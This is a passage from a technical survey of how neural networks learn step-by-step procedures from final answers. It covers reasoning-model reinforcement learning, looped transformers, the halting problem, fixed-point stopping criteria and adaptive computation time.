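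However, the model, like those in the single-pass tests, had already read worked solutions in pretraining. DeepSeek reports in an appendix to its paper that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and that some of the web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. The model's starting accuracy of 15.6% on AIME fits that account, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guessing would almost never succeed.

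Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested R1-Zero's base model on 500 maths questions. Before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha!" and checked its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The team also found that the usual form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the training update by its length, so long wrong answers receive a weaker penalty per token. Longer responses may therefore be partly a side effect of the algorithm.

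Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that practically never used the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. It usually appeared when the training data changed. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a middle stage of pretraining whose data included written reasoning. Of 14 models that didn't use the word before training on reasoning from other models, 13 began using it.

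Reinforcement learning strengthened OLMo-3's existing habit of writing "wait" after errors, but it also made the model write the word more often after correct steps. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in partly finished solutions and let the model continue. "Wait" soon followed 47.1% of the errors before reinforcement learning and 73.7% afterwards. For correct steps, the share rose from 19.9% to 25.4%.

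The word "wait" is only a rough sign of reflection, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge, since a model can check its work without writing it. In one exception, a run from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started using the word during reinforcement learning, although that model may have seen reasoning traces in pretraining. The comparisons between models with different training histories are also observational, because the models differ in more than one respect.

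The large accuracy gains should also be interpreted carefully. Kou and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.9% to 76.0% on MATH-500. But Liu, Chen and colleagues got 69.0% on the same benchmark from the same model without further training, by giving it only the question and no instructions. The two studies sampled answers differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of the apparent gain may come from learning to handle the prompt.

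The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects and strengthens reasoning that large models already produce. None of these studies tested this directly by training a large model on text without written reasoning. The networks of Ran-Milo and colleagues found a step-by-step procedure without any pretraining, so networks can discover one from answers alone. But their networks had only a small set of numbers to write, the task included easy examples, and the run stopped automatically, none of which is true of competition maths.

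### Right answers by other steps

A reward for the final answer, like answers-only data in general, can't favour the original procedure over others that work. On school maths problems, STaR's successful solutions had the same number of calculations as the human solution only 53% to 57% of the time. When the numbers differed, the model usually took fewer steps. Some of these solutions skipped steps, while others were valid alternatives, such as one that ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in one step. On CommonsenseQA, some rewarded working merely asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked about.

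The two-chain task also has an inefficient solution. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a network can earn almost the full reward by stepping mostly backwards and occasionally forwards, as long as it almost never switches chains. Such a network can take arbitrarily many steps to reach the right end. Under their assumptions, training led to the direct route instead, so this outcome came from how gradients change the network and not from the reward.

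In larger models, reward can also change how they write their steps. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek had to add a separate reward for consistent language in its next model, which slightly lowered accuracy. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait" and then rewarded it for right answers. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "Wait" no longer appeared in a sample of 3 million tokens.

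## Networks that repeat one block of layers

A network that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps can perform more sequential steps if it has more layers, but each new layer adds parameters to train. A looped network instead applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own internal state. A four-layer block looped eight times is 32 layers deep but has only four layers' worth of parameters. The number of loops can grow with the problem, and nobody has to supply written steps. The design also fits the theory of Joshi and colleagues, in which a hidden process applies a single rule T times.

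### The counter as a loop

A looped network has access to the whole input x and updates its state s by the same function each time:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x)

To run the counter modulo 3, the state could hold the position of the next symbol to read and the current value. With the input 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, it would go through these states:

| After loop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
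| Next position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing is left to read after loop 8, so loop 9 leaves the state unchanged. Such a state is called a fixed point of f, and a network that reaches one can run extra loops without changing its answer. However, f does not have to follow this procedure, and the pairing method would need only three loops.

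In answers-only training, the loss depends only on the value after loop 8, but gradient descent still reaches the earlier loops by working backwards. It calculates how a small change in s(8) would change the loss, then how a change in s(7) would change s(8), and so on. Since all eight loops use the same parameters, the gradient is a sum of eight terms, one for each use of the block:

gradient = Σₜ (effect of s(T) on the loss) × (effect of s(t) on s(T)) × (effect of the parameters on s(t) within loop t)

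The middle factor is a product with one term for every loop between t and T. If each term were 0.5, the first of the eight loops would count 1/128 as much as the last, and if each were 2, it would count 128 times as much. Networks with many loops can therefore be hard to train.

The gradient also doesn't give the correct value after loop 3, only the small change to f that would bring the final answer closer to the correct one. Shorter inputs help because, for the one-symbol input 2, for example, the network runs only one loop, so the correct answer is a direct target for f. In an ordinary stack of layers, this example would train only the layers that handle the first step, but here it trains the block that handles every step.

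### Binary multiplication on a grid

The Neural GPU, an early network of this kind, stores its state in a grid of cells (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015, *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*). It starts with the input in the first column and repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours by the same learned rule, much like a cellular automaton. For an input of n symbols, it updates the grid n times. The loss compared the final grid with all the digits of the answer, with no targets for the steps in between.

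After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best networks added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in the tests. They had about 30,000 parameters, while an LSTM with about 200,000 couldn't learn 20-bit multiplication.

To find such a network, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks with different settings and random starts, beginning with short numbers and moving to longer ones once the network had learned the short ones. Usually only a few of the 729 worked at 2,000 bits, although a significant fraction worked at 200. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) later reported that all its trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training.

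A network that multiplies long random numbers correctly may still not have learned multiplication completely. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes a network with nearly perfect results on 100-digit decimal numbers that multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when a long row of zeros preceded each 2. Random test numbers almost never have so many leading zeros, so they are unlikely to reveal this failure.

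### Running parities and mazes

Setting the number of loops by the input's length is inconvenient when length doesn't predict difficulty well. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped convolutional networks with a fixed number of loops on easy problems, then ran them for more loops on harder ones. With 20 loops, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes. With five more loops, they solved over 70%.

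Their other main task was parity. The target was the parity after each bit, so it included every intermediate state of the two-state counter as well as the final parity. For example, the target for the input 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 was 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The loss applied only after the last loop, so training didn't specify when the network should settle on each output bit, but the early bits gave it easy cases to learn from. In an example that Schwarzschild and colleagues show, the network settled the bits roughly from first to last. For mazes, the target marked every square on the shortest path, so it showed the complete solution but none of the search for it.

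These networks often lost a correct answer when they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking and propose two remedies. The first, recall, feeds the original problem, the x in f(s(t), x), into the block at every loop so that it can't be lost. The second is a training method in which the network runs for a random number of loops without recording gradients, then for another random number of loops with gradients recorded. The loss then compares its output with the full solution. This trains the network to improve partial solutions and prevents it from learning steps that only work at a particular loop, such as loop 5.

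After training on 32-bit strings with at most 30 loops, networks with both remedies solved 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 loops, while networks with neither solved none. Networks with recall alone reached the same final accuracy but took about twice as many loops. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with recall alone reached 83% accuracy and those with both remedies reached 97%, while networks without recall failed. With 2,000 loops, the networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

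Bansal and colleagues also replaced a network's state halfway through solving one maze with its state from a different maze. Networks with recall went back to solving the maze in the input. Their state also changed less and less from loop to loop, as expected near a fixed point.

### Textbook algorithms without their steps

The CLRS benchmark covers 30 textbook algorithms, including sorting and shortest paths. It supplies each algorithm's intermediate steps, called hints, so researchers can train the same looped network with or without them. According to *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), the benchmark also supplies the number of steps, and training on hints mostly lowered accuracy on larger inputs.

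Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained on inputs with at most 16 items and tested on 64. The only targets were the final outputs, such as a pointer from each number to the next smaller one. They set the number of loops themselves, at one per item for lists and five per item for graphs. A selection of their scores, where 100 is perfect:

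| Task | Final output only | Ordinary hints | Best method with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 90.7 | 75.3 | 92.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.95 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 97.0 | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| Floyd–Warshall (all shortest paths) | 42.2 | 46.5 | 72.2 |

The network trained without hints beat ordinary training on hints in 14 of 18 tasks. That count slightly overstates the result, because four of the tasks are sorting algorithms, which a network trained only on unsorted and sorted lists can't distinguish. The best method with hints still outperformed the network on most tasks.

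Rodionov and Prokhorenkova raised the sorting score to 98.7 by also training the network to form similar internal states for lists in the same relative order, such as 3, 9, 5 and 10, 40, 20. The added training includes no intermediate steps, but it does build in the knowledge that only the order matters.

The sorting network had almost all of its final pointers after the first few loops, and giving it far more loops hardly changed the score. It didn't reproduce insertion sort, which places one item at a time. Hints for a sequential algorithm may harm a parallel network by forcing it to work in sequence.

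### Loops matched to the length

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to transformers. Each training example contained an input, its final answer and the number of loops T, which grew with the input's length. They computed the loss only after loop T. Their method needs less supervision than training on the intermediate steps but more than training on answers alone, because someone has to know how many steps each example takes.

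Training inputs ranged in length from 1 to about 20, so the shorter examples provided targets for the block after fewer loops. The trained network computed parity almost perfectly on more than 40 bits, and it added and copied almost perfectly on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training.

Two of the comparison networks help separate the causes of the result. One also repeated a block but always ran 20 loops and produced its answer one token at a time. It outperformed an ordinary transformer on some tasks but did worse than the main method, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. The other produced its answer all at once, like the main method, but had 20 times as many layers as the repeated block, each with its own parameters. It had trouble with addition even at the lengths used in training, which Fan and colleagues attribute mainly to the difficulty of training such a deep network.

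### What a looped transformer computes

Good results on longer inputs don't show what happens inside the loop. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined small looped transformers trained only on final answers. In their main task, the input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network has to follow the relations in order. This is an automaton like the counter, with entities as states and relations as input symbols. The relation tables aren't in the input, so the network has to learn them.

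In the version based on Fan and colleagues' work, the number of loops matched the input's length. The network learned a loop very close to the counter's in the table above. One fixed position held the current entity and attended to the next relation at each loop. Liang and colleagues could read every intermediate entity at that position, even on inputs longer than those in training. When they replaced the entity there with one from another example, the network applied the original input's next relation to the new entity, which is strong evidence that it used the stored value.

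The network also marked which relations it had already applied. When the researchers overwrote one relation's internal state with the state it has after use, the network skipped that relation, and its accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back the difference between the unused and used states raised accuracy to 93.8%. The researchers had measured this difference at earlier positions, and it still worked at a step beyond the training range.

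A second version, based on work by Harsh Kohli and colleagues, ran a random number of loops in training, regardless of input length, so it had no information about the number of steps. It learned a different method, in which the current entity moved along the list of relations from one position to the next. This version generalised to longer inputs in three of the task's six variants, while the first did so in all six. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the missing step count may not be the reason the second generalised less.

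Both broke down on much longer inputs. On inputs of length 30, the first version got only 5.5% of the steps between 12 and 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced its current state with the one from a matching run of length 20, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The network still had a usable rule for the next step, but the state it applied the rule to had deteriorated. The networks rarely recovered from an error, so small error rates add up. A network that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without error about 74% of the time and 300 steps about 5%.

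On a different task, networks generalised without going through the expected states. Each step multiplied the current number by an input number, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and the multiplier is 10, starting values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the network no longer needs to store which it had. With M = 50, the first version gave correct answers on longer inputs, but most of the early states were barely readable. When M is prime, a nonzero multiplier never merges two values. The first version generalised with all five composite numbers tested, but with only one of the three primes (11, but not 19 or 29).

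### Looped language models

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters around a repeated block. Two layers turn the text into internal states, a block of four layers runs r times, and two final layers predict the next token. With r = 32, the model is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The block updates a state that starts as random noise, and it receives the text again at every loop, as in the networks of Bansal and colleagues.

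Training used a random number of loops, about 32 on average and occasionally many more. To save memory, the gradient was computed through only the last eight loops. The earlier loops still change as the model learns, because they use the same parameters, but the gradient doesn't directly account for how their states affect the prediction.

Geiping and colleagues report that extra loops improved the model's results on reasoning benchmarks, "sometimes dramatically", up to computation equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. That figure refers only to computation and doesn't mean the model performs like one of that size. Results kept improving over more loops on school maths problems than on simple science questions.

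The model needed no specially written demonstrations, but it didn't learn from answers alone. It was trained to predict every next token in 800 billion tokens of text, much of it code and mathematical reasoning. Where that text spells out a solution, each written step was a training target, so the training data showed much of the working even though the computation in the loops is hidden.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop also adds computation, because it is another full pass through the block, and memory use, because standard implementations store separate attention data for each loop.

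The Ouro language models, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also repeat a block of layers during pretraining. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which run a shared block up to four times and use a learned gate to decide when to stop. When a model is trained with such a gate, it makes a prediction after every loop, and the loss is a weighted sum of the prediction errors.

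Repeating the final target in this way adds no information about the hidden states and can conflict with them. In the counter example, the target would be 1 after every loop, while the running value is 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A network that output its running value would be wrong after five of the eight loops. Such a loss favours methods that reach the answer early. A network can still keep a running value in a part of its state that doesn't affect the output, but its early predictions will often be guesses. By contrast, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) applies the loss only to the final output of its looped transformer.

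Popescu and colleagues also trained small looped transformers on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression. The networks were trained to output the value of the whole expression after each of six loops, without being given the intermediate results or the number of operations. They came close to the highest possible accuracy, and harder expressions needed more loops. The training data again mixed easy and hard examples.

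### The right values after every loop

In a similar task, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, made the intermediate targets explicit. Each problem is a set of linked equations modulo 23, such as

a = 20, b = 2, c = 6, d = a + b, e = b + c, g = d × e

and the network must find every variable. After loop 1, the targets are the values of a, b and c. After loop 2, they also include d = 22 and e = 8, and after loop 3, g = 15. The number of loops grows with the longest chain of dependent equations.

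The network also converts its state into discrete symbols after each loop, which prevents small errors from accumulating. During training, the researchers corrupted some of the values so that the network would learn to correct mistakes. The network trained on problems with up to 32 variables and solved problems with 128 almost perfectly. Without the conversion to symbols and the training on corrupted values, accuracy declined gradually as the problems grew. A transformer trained to write out its working did well up to 32 variables but failed soon after about 40.

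This is training on the intermediate steps, even though the network writes no text. Altabaa and colleagues also trained a looped network without targets for each loop. It failed on all but small problems, even at sizes it had seen in training, and did only slightly better than an ordinary transformer. Its final target contained the values of all the variables, so training still supplied the intermediate results. But the training didn't specify which results to compute at which loop, and the network didn't adjust the number of loops to the problem. The comparison can't show how much each of these two differences mattered.

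### Easier to find or easier to extend

Repetition clearly makes long computations easier to represent and extend. Whether it makes the procedure easier to find depends on what else the training supplied:

| Work | Size in training | Success at | Supplied besides the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and Sutskever | 20 bits | 2,000 bits | one loop per symbol, short numbers first |
| Bansal and colleagues | 32 bits | 512 bits | the parity after every bit |
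| Fan and colleagues | about 20 bits | over 40 bits | the number of loops, short inputs first |
| Altabaa and colleagues | 32 variables | 128 variables | the right values for each loop |

All these networks had easier cases to learn from, either as shorter inputs or as parts of a longer target. Repetition makes such cases more useful for finding the procedure, because whatever the block learns from them is available at every later step. Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM, which repeats its rule at every symbol, learned the counter from final states at mixed lengths, but their transformer didn't. In the two-fact task, reusing the same parameters in every layer let a transformer answer two-step questions about facts it had seen only on their own.

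However, a shared block doesn't solve the search problem in general. The rules in Joshi and colleagues' hardness theorem repeat a single step, and the theorem covers every fast learner, including one whose network has exactly the right loop. A loop also doesn't help find the 12 hidden bits in the parity problem. *DART* (2026), which concerns the same easy-to-hard problems as the maze networks, calls the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions a key challenge.

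A stricter test would train a looped network on counters of one fixed length, with only the last state as the target. Ordinary transformers fail at this even with eight numbers modulo 60. The looped networks that learned arithmetic or automata were trained on mixed lengths or with more detailed targets, so their results don't show whether a looped network could learn this task.

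## What can be known about whether a hidden computation has halted

Researchers specified how many loops most of the looped networks in the previous section should run. Without a specified number, a network has to determine when to give its answer. It might wait until the computation has halted, but "halted" could mean that the original process has halted, that the learner's own simulation has halted, or that the learner's answer has stopped changing.

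The process in the first section halves a number until the result is odd. From 40 it goes through 20 and 10 to 5, so it halts after three steps. Suppose a looped network has learned to give the same answers and always halts after 20 loops. On the input 40, its answer might be 5 from loop 2 onwards, which matches neither the loop where the network halts nor the step where the original process halts.

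### Runtimes that the data leave out

Data containing only inputs and answers show that 40 leads to 5 but not how long this took, and programs with the same outputs can have very different runtimes. Halving the input until it is odd gives its largest odd divisor. Another program could find the same answer by testing 39, 37, 35 and so on until one divides 40.

| Input | Answer | Halvings | Odd numbers tested |
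|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 40 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| 48 | 3 | 4 | 23 |

The halving program takes more steps on 32 than on 40, while the testing program takes fewer, so the answers don't even determine which of two inputs took longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* makes the general point that computability concerns what a machine computes, not how it does so.

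A learner can't always assume that the original process was the fastest one possible, because Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program. Someone who knows that the process works by halving can count the steps for any input, but they have to learn about the halving from something other than the answers.

The data also contain only runs that ended. Zero is even, and half of zero is zero, so the halving process never halts on the input 0 and produces no training example for it. A network trained on the other inputs will still output something for 0, and nothing in its training indicates that this is a mistake. Logging unanswered requests would help only a little, because a missing answer shows only that the run hadn't finished when the log was made.

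If the learner has found a shortcut, its computation may contain no step that corresponds to the original halt. In binary, halving an even number removes a final zero. The number 40 is 101000, and removing all the final zeros at once gives 101, which is 5. This method never passes through 20 or 10, so it has no third step at which to stop. A single pass through a transformer also uses the same number of layers for 32, 40 and 48. Such a network could still learn to report the number of halvings by counting the zeros it removes, but only if its training required that number.

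### The halting problem

A learner that has acquired an explicit procedure can run it step by step and recognise when it halts. But if the procedure is still running after a million steps, it may halt at the next step or never.

The halting problem is to write a program that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program eventually halts on any given input. No such program exists. If one did, called H, someone could use it to build a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if it is no, G halts. When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong.

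Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that neither the term "halting problem" nor this proof appears in his work, and that he designed his machines to run forever. He essentially proved that no general method can determine whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is computably equivalent to the halting problem. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) partly supports an earlier claim that the term first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

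The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but for many individual programs the question is easy to settle. Repeatedly halving a positive whole number must end, because each step makes the number smaller and it can't fall below 1. Software tools can prove automatically that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. A learner may therefore be able to prove that its own simulation will halt. That proof shows that the original process halts only if the simulation follows that process on the input in question.

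### Machines with limited memory

The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable applies to programs with unlimited memory. With a fixed amount of memory, the problem is solvable in principle. For example, a deterministic machine, whose present state fully determines its next one, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states if its total state is 10 bits. If it runs for 1,024 steps without halting, it has been in 1,025 states, counting the starting one, so at least one state must have occurred twice. The machine does the same thing after the second occurrence as it did after the first, so it repeats the same cycle for ever and never halts.

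The total state includes everything that can affect what happens next. For a Turing machine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the contents of the tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. For the counter, the total state includes the unread input. The counter's value is 0 after steps 2, 5 and 7 of the running example, but the counter isn't in a cycle because it has different symbols left to read each time.

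An earlier section estimated how many examples it takes to learn a Turing machine with 10 states and three tape symbols. If such a machine stays within 20 cells of tape, it has

10 × 20 × 3²⁰ ≈ 700 billion

possible total states. A simulator could count that many steps and would also notice if the machine left the 20 cells. Each further cell roughly triples the number, and with an unlimited tape there is no bound.

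The bound soon becomes too large to use. At 100 bits it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. For a looped network whose state is 1,000 16-bit numbers, the bound has more than 4,800 digits.

A simulator can stop before reaching the bound if the total state repeats. A repeat after 12 steps, for example, proves that the run will never halt. The proof fails for random processes, such as a language model that samples its next token, because the same state can lead to different next states.

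### Halting as a fixed point

The shortest possible cycle is a fixed point, where a single state repeats. If s(9) equals s(8) in a looped network with update rule f and input x, then

s(10) = f(s(9), x) = f(s(8), x) = s(9)

and the same holds at every later loop. This requires that the rule is deterministic, that neither the rule nor the input changes, and that s is the whole state. In the looped counter, the value is 2 after both loop 3 and loop 4, but the position of the next symbol has moved on, so the state isn't a fixed point.

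A designer can represent a halt by making the finished state a fixed point, as in the looped counter after loop 8. Joshi and colleagues suggest padding shorter chains to a fixed length, which has a similar effect.

A process can be at a fixed point without having halted. When the halving process starts from 0, its number stays at 0 and never passes the test for an odd number. A simulator that treated every fixed point as a halt would return 0, although the original process never returns an answer. The rest of the run can be predicted from the fixed point, and in this case it never ends.

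### When the state has almost stopped changing

The state of a neural network is a list of numbers, and it may change less and less without two successive states ever being equal. Whether a small change means the state is near a fixed point depends on the update rule.

It does if the rule is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two states brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor K below 1. If d is the distance between states, then

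d(f(a), f(b)) ≤ K · d(a, b)

for all states a and b. For lists of real numbers, Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 guarantees that such a rule has exactly one fixed point and that the state approaches it from any start.

Suppose K is 0.9 and the last update moved the state by 0.01. The next update can move it by at most 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, the one after that by at most 0.0081, and so on. From the new state, all future movement adds up to at most

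0.009 + 0.0081 + 0.00729 + … = 0.009 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.09

The new state is therefore within 0.09 of the fixed point, and the state before it is within 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. Notes published by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the general bound for the new state as K/(1 − K) times the last change. Berinde (2002) points out that such a bound provides a direct stopping criterion.

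The same last change of 0.01 can mean very different things:

| Factor K | Greatest possible distance from the new state to the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 |

The bound can also show that an answer is final. Suppose the state is a single number and the network answers 1 when that number is above 0.5. If the number is now 0.7 and can move by at most 0.09 in total, it can't fall below 0.61, so the answer can't change. If the number is now 0.55, the same bound allows it to fall to 0.46, so the answer might become 0.

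A second bound in the NTNU notes uses only the first change, so it shows in advance how many updates are enough. After m updates, the distance to the fixed point is at most Kᵐ/(1 − K) times the first change. If K is 0.9 and the first change is 1, 44 updates are enough to get within 0.1.

Many useful rules are not contractions. A contraction has only one fixed point for each input, but the looped counter has three, one for each value it can hold after reading the last symbol. A different design could avoid this by storing all eight running values and recomputing each one from the value before it and the next input symbol, which would bring it to the right state within eight loops from any start. The maze networks that returned to the right maze after researchers replaced their state halfway through may work more like this design, although that experiment doesn't show that their rule is a contraction.

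If the update rule is not a contraction, a small change in the state does not guarantee that the state is near a fixed point. Consider the rule f(s) = s + 1/s, starting from s = 1. When the state reaches 100, the next update moves it by only about 0.01, and later updates are smaller still. But the state passes 200 after about 15,000 more steps and continues to grow without limit, because the rule has no fixed point. The rule does bring any two states closer together, but the factor by which it does so approaches 1 as the states grow, so no single K below 1 works for all pairs.

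Researchers can measure how fast a trained network's state settles on a sample of inputs, but these measurements don't prove that its rule is a contraction. The condition has to hold for every pair of states, or at least for every pair in a region that the network never leaves. A network may settle steadily for 50 loops and then enter a part of its state space where small differences between states grow.

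### An output that changes at step 100

A learner that sees only a process's output has even less information about whether the process has halted. Suppose a process counts up from 1, adding one at each step, and outputs 0 until the count reaches 100, when it outputs 1. A learner that stops after 50 unchanged outputs will give the wrong answer, and waiting for 1,000 would fail on a similar process that counts to 2,000. A learner that saw the whole state could tell that the process hadn't settled, because the count changes at every step.

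Ordinary mathematical searches can behave this way. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program that outputs 0 until it finds a value that isn't prime would output 0 for its first 40 checks and change at the 41st.

To know that an output of 0 is final, the learner must know that the process will never output 1. For programs in general, this is the printing problem, which Turing showed is undecidable.

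### Answers that are right in the limit

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* study procedures that eventually give the right answer but never indicate that they have finished. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) considers algorithms that produce an endless series of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same. Gold's later theorem on learning functions uses the same idea, with programs as the guesses.

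Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considers yes-or-no questions for which a machine may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be right, but there may be no way to tell whether the current answer is the last. Putnam describes these questions as decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always trusts the machine's latest answer will make only a finite number of mistakes, but can never be sure that the mistakes are over.

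In this sense, a machine can solve the halting problem. It starts with the answer "doesn't halt" and simulates the program, changing its answer to "halts" if the program halts. If the program runs forever, the machine keeps its first answer. The machine therefore changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is correct for every program.

The answer "doesn't halt" always remains provisional. A program that could detect when the machine's answer had become final would solve the halting problem in the ordinary sense, because one could wait until then and read the answer. No program can do this for every case.

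Putnam also studies questions for which the machine changes its answer at most a fixed number of times, whatever the input. One example is whether program A halts while program B runs forever. The machine answers "no" at first, changes to "yes" if A halts while B is still running, and changes back to "no" if B halts later. The answer is final after the second change, but a "yes" is never certain because B could still halt. Knowing the limit therefore guarantees that an answer is final only after the machine has used up its changes.

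Putnam proves that the questions a machine can answer if it may change its answer finitely many times are exactly those it could decide outright if it could look up whether any given program halts. No such machine can determine, for every program, whether that program halts on every possible input.

Both definitions require the final answer to be correct. Training doesn't guarantee this, so a network's answer can stop changing while it is still wrong. Even a proof that the network has reached a fixed point would show only that further loops won't change the answer.

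## Stopping rules and how well they work

A network that sets its own running time needs a rule for when to stop. It can learn to write an end token, or a trained unit can read the network's internal state after each loop and estimate whether to stop. Other rules need no training and stop the network when its predictions look confident or no longer change.

### End tokens

A language model's text ends when the end token, a special symbol in its vocabulary, scores higher than every other token. This token follows the last word of each training example, and the model learns to predict it like any other token.

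In answers-only data, the end token comes right after the answer, so it marks where the text ends, not when the hidden computation finishes.

Dräger (2026) examined how small recurrent networks time the end token in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*. Each network read eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, then wrote the copies and the end token. Five ordinary recurrent networks all learned to count down the remaining copies, although training included no countdown signal. With two copies left to write, a network's state was nearly the same whether the instruction had asked for three copies or four. Dräger then changed the state at the boundary between two copies to resemble the state with one fewer copy left. The networks stopped one copy early and wrote the whole shortened sequence correctly in 94.4% of new cases.

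Five networks of another type, linear state space models, used a different method to time their stopping. Their state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, each rotating at its own fixed speed like the hand of a clock. The pairs' effects on the end token's score largely cancel during copying and add up near the right moment to stop. Dräger rotated the part of the state that depends on the requested number of copies by a random angle in each pair. The networks still copied the symbols correctly, but they stopped at the intended step in less than 5% of runs.

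Stopping was easy for these networks because the input gave the number of copies and every sequence had eight symbols, so they only had to count down from a known total.

### A chance of stopping after each loop

A halting unit is a small trained part of a network that reads the state after each loop t and outputs λ_t, the chance of stopping now if the network hasn't stopped already. The chance of stopping at exactly loop t also depends on having continued every time before:

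p_t = λ_t × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_{t−1})

If the unit outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the chances are:

| Loop | Output λ_t | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping here | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.504 | 0.874 |

The remaining 0.126 goes to the fourth loop if four is the maximum. Once trained, the network can stop at the first loop where the total reaches a chosen threshold, as Popescu and colleagues describe, instead of stopping at random. With a threshold of 0.5, this run stops after loop 3, and with 0.9 it continues to loop 4.

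*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Alex Graves, 2016) introduced an early halting unit, Adaptive Computation Time (ACT). ACT adds up the outputs and stops when the sum reaches 1, or in practice a value just below 1. With the same three outputs, the sum goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 1.2, so the network stops after loop 3. The third loop gets only the remaining weight, 0.6, and the network's result is an average of the three loops' results, weighted 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

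*PonderNet* (2021) uses the formula for p_t and averages losses instead of results, weighting the loss of each loop's answer by the chance of stopping at that loop.

### Why training can collapse to one loop or to the maximum

Graves observes that a network with no limit on its updates tends to run for as long as possible, because this delays predictions that could be wrong. ACT therefore adds a "ponder cost" to the loss. This term is a constant chosen by the designer, multiplied by the sum of the number of loops and the remainder, which is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 in the example.

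*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) explains that reducing this cost raises the earlier outputs, so the network stops sooner. If the first output rises from 0.1 to 0.2, for instance, the cost falls from 3.6 to 3.5.

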